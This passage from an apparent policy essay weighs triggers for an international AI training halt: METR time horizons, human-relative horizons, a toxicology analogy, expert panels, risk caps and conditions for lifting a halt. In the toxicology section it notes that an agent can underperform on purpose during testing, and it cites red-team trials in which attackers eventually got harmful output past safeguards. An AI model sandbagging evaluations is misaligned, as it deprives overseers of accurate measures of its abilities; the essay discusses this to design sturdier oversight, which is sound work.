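A budget set in money has a different drawback, because the same sum can buy more attempts over time. On AISI's hardest simulated network, $1,000 pays for two median runs with GPT-6 Astra or five with its successor. Cheaper chips alone can lower prices, so a model could cross the threshold without being retrained, and stopping training wouldn't reverse that. A money budget therefore makes more sense for rules about who may run existing models, while a budget set in attempts makes more sense for a halt to training.

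### The whole success curve

METR's fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a treaty that cites both the 50% and the 80% horizon specifies the whole curve. A third level could add information only if evaluators measured success at that level directly instead of reading it off the curve.

A treaty could also combine the two horizons by taking their geometric mean, which gives the horizon at 67% success, or two successes for every failure. Thresholds of eight hours at 50% and 80 minutes at 80% would become a single threshold of about 3 hours 16 minutes. Opus 4.6 (3 hours 44 minutes) and Mythos Preview cross it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro (3 hours 6 minutes) falls just short. The parties would have only one number to negotiate, but a 67% threshold has no particular connection to any harm.

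Publishing the curve is useful even if the treaty cites only one point on it. Governments could then see whether a model that stays below the threshold is unusually strong at short tasks or at long ones, and ask for more tests.

### The length at which AI outperforms people

A fixed success rate does not account for how often people fail. The skilled people who attempted METR's tasks had a 50% horizon of about 98 minutes, and extending their success curve gives them about a 3% chance of completing a one-month task. An analysis posted on LessWrong in early 2026 therefore proposed measuring the longest task at which an AI system is still more reliable than those people, which is where the two success curves cross.

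For example, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, longer than the human one, but its success rate fell faster as tasks got longer. The two success curves crossed at 269 minutes, so GPT-5 was more reliable than people only on tasks shorter than that.

This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every seven months over the same period. The author also fitted an accelerating curve, which projects that AI would overtake METR's human testers at every task length around mid-2026. The ordinary horizon could still be far short of a month at that point. The author concluded that a short 80% horizon is poor evidence that human-level AI is years away.

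The crossing point becomes extremely unstable when the curves have similar slopes. Claude Opus 4.5's curve was almost parallel to the human one, and its horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The author told readers not to take this number literally. When the author tried a stronger human baseline, in which people succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon dropped to 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

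METR's later corrections would have a similar effect. They made Opus 4.5's curve steeper, and the corrected curve crosses the old human curve at under 100 hours. METR has also said that its testers lacked proper incentives. Better-paid testers would probably succeed more often, which would shorten the measured horizon of every AI system. A party that wanted to keep training could therefore delay the halt just by calling for a fairer test of the humans.

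The measure is suited to the reasonable question of when AI will match people at long projects. But it is a bad trigger for a halt, and it has little to do with harms that an agent less reliable than a person could cause by making a thousand attempts.

### Two doses in toxicology

Toxicologists faced a similar choice of level, and they classify poisons by the LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals. In the United Nations classification system, a substance belongs to the most dangerous class for swallowing if its LD50 is at most 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The 50% level is convenient for ranking substances because it takes the fewest animals to locate.

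To set a safe limit for a chemical, regulators often start from the dose at which a small share of animals, such as 10%, show a harmful effect. They take the lower end of that dose's confidence interval and divide it by a safety factor, often 100. They start from this low dose rather than the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals, because two poisons with the same LD50 can differ greatly at small doses if one has a flatter dose-response curve.

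By analogy, a 50% horizon would serve to rank models, while a halt threshold would depend on the task length at which a model has a small chance of causing harm. The protective level would be a success rate below 50%, because the agent's success is the outcome to avoid. Using the cautious end of the interval would also mean halting when the upper end of the interval for a model's horizon reaches the threshold.

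The comparison with toxicity testing is imperfect in several ways. A laboratory can measure a lower response rate by giving smaller doses to enough animals, but measuring a lower success rate for an AI agent requires longer tasks, and test suites contain few of them. Animals in a trial also respond more or less independently, whereas an agent's runs on one task tend to succeed or fail together. Unlike a poison, an agent can underperform on purpose, and people can run it many more times after it fails. Success on a software task also isn't a harm in itself, so evaluators would still have to show which tasks indicate which dangers.

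### Letting experts decide

Several proposals rely on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers. Under the treaty described in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, countries pause when government AI safety institutes find that the risks have become unacceptable. A note from the research organisation Forethought proposes that the United States pause for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress. A panel of leading experts would decide when it had begun, guided by AI benchmarks, investment and economic indicators.

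The case for an expert panel is strongest where a single number misleads. Experts could have seen that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was doubtful, or that GPT-5.6 Sol was too capable to ignore despite having no reliable figure. METR considered both levels in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but didn't let either decide the outcome automatically. It projected that OpenAI's best 50% horizon would be at most about 13 hours by April 2026, expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, and considered how much worse agents do in messy real work. It concluded that further development over the six months to April 2026 carried a low risk of automating AI research or of rogue replication.

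Panels can be slow or wrong. One reader of the Forethought note worried that experts would declare the explosion too early because some benchmark had been met, or that everyone would wait for a moment that never came while gradual dangers built up. Forethought accepts that if progress were very fast, a delay between the decision and the meeting could be fatal, and suggests agreeing beforehand that the pause starts immediately.

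AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026, would replace the benchmark with an estimate of risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate a company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average, for example at about 1% a month. The post contrasts this with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

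Unlike a task-horizon limit, a limit on risk rewards a company for making its models safer as well as for slowing down. But the method of combining assessors' estimates becomes a new subject of dispute. If three equally weighted assessors put the monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, the average is nearly 1.9% and the company must stop. Under a rule that used the median, 0.5%, it could continue. AI Futures Project also expects companies to put pressure on assessors, and warns that a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it dislikes. It regards the risk limit as the ideal but suggests starting with simpler rules.

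Rival countries have even more reason to distrust each other's experts. A numerical threshold could reduce the effects of that distrust if it served as a backstop. The panel could order a halt earlier, but crossing the threshold would start one without a vote. The panel could still use its judgement in cases the threshold misses, but a deadlock would no longer allow training to continue once the threshold was crossed. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to win support for it. *Article IV* has a similar rule, requiring a two-thirds vote of the agency's executive council for exceptions to its limits.

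### Lifting a halt

A model's abilities don't fade during a halt, so waiting won't bring its time horizon back under the threshold, but a correction can lower the measured value. METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and later corrected this to 12. If a correction below the threshold were enough to restart training, developers would have a reason to challenge the statistics. Requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below the threshold would prevent most such restarts. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is still above 60 hours.

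Apart from such corrections, lifting a halt requires evidence about safety, and a success rate of 50% or 80% is far too low for that. Even a safeguard that stops 99% of attacks will probably fail at least once in 100 attacks. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 attacks in a row without a failure. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000.

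Even a long test can miss weaknesses. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. After an open challenge let more people try, several succeeded within five days. For harms that attackers can cause by trying repeatedly, the condition for lifting a halt should therefore specify both how much effort the safeguards withstood and how often they held.

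The same paper grades possible conditions for relaxing an agreement and finds that the more accurate ones are usually harder to verify. A fixed end date is easy to verify but reveals little about the danger. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations is the most accurate condition, but it is harder to verify. An expert council could judge this progress, but governments might be more or less cautious than the council, or weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently, and see its verdict as a loss of sovereignty. None of the eight arms-control and environmental agreements in the survey, which include the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, has criteria for ending the agreement once it has achieved its purpose.

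The paper recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties can't agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Five years could be too long for a pause that depends on voluntary cooperation. In Gan's illustrative model, matching safety research that each side can verify extends cooperation from 18.9 months to 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, still less than three years. This suggests the parties should agree on the conditions for restarting before the halt begins, or very soon after.

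Restarting would also have to be gradual, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues limit computing power, although they would prefer to limit capabilities directly. An agency can't authorise "training up to a 16-hour horizon", but it can raise the compute limit by a small step, have evaluators test the resulting model, and allow the next step only if the model's abilities and safeguards meet the agreed conditions.
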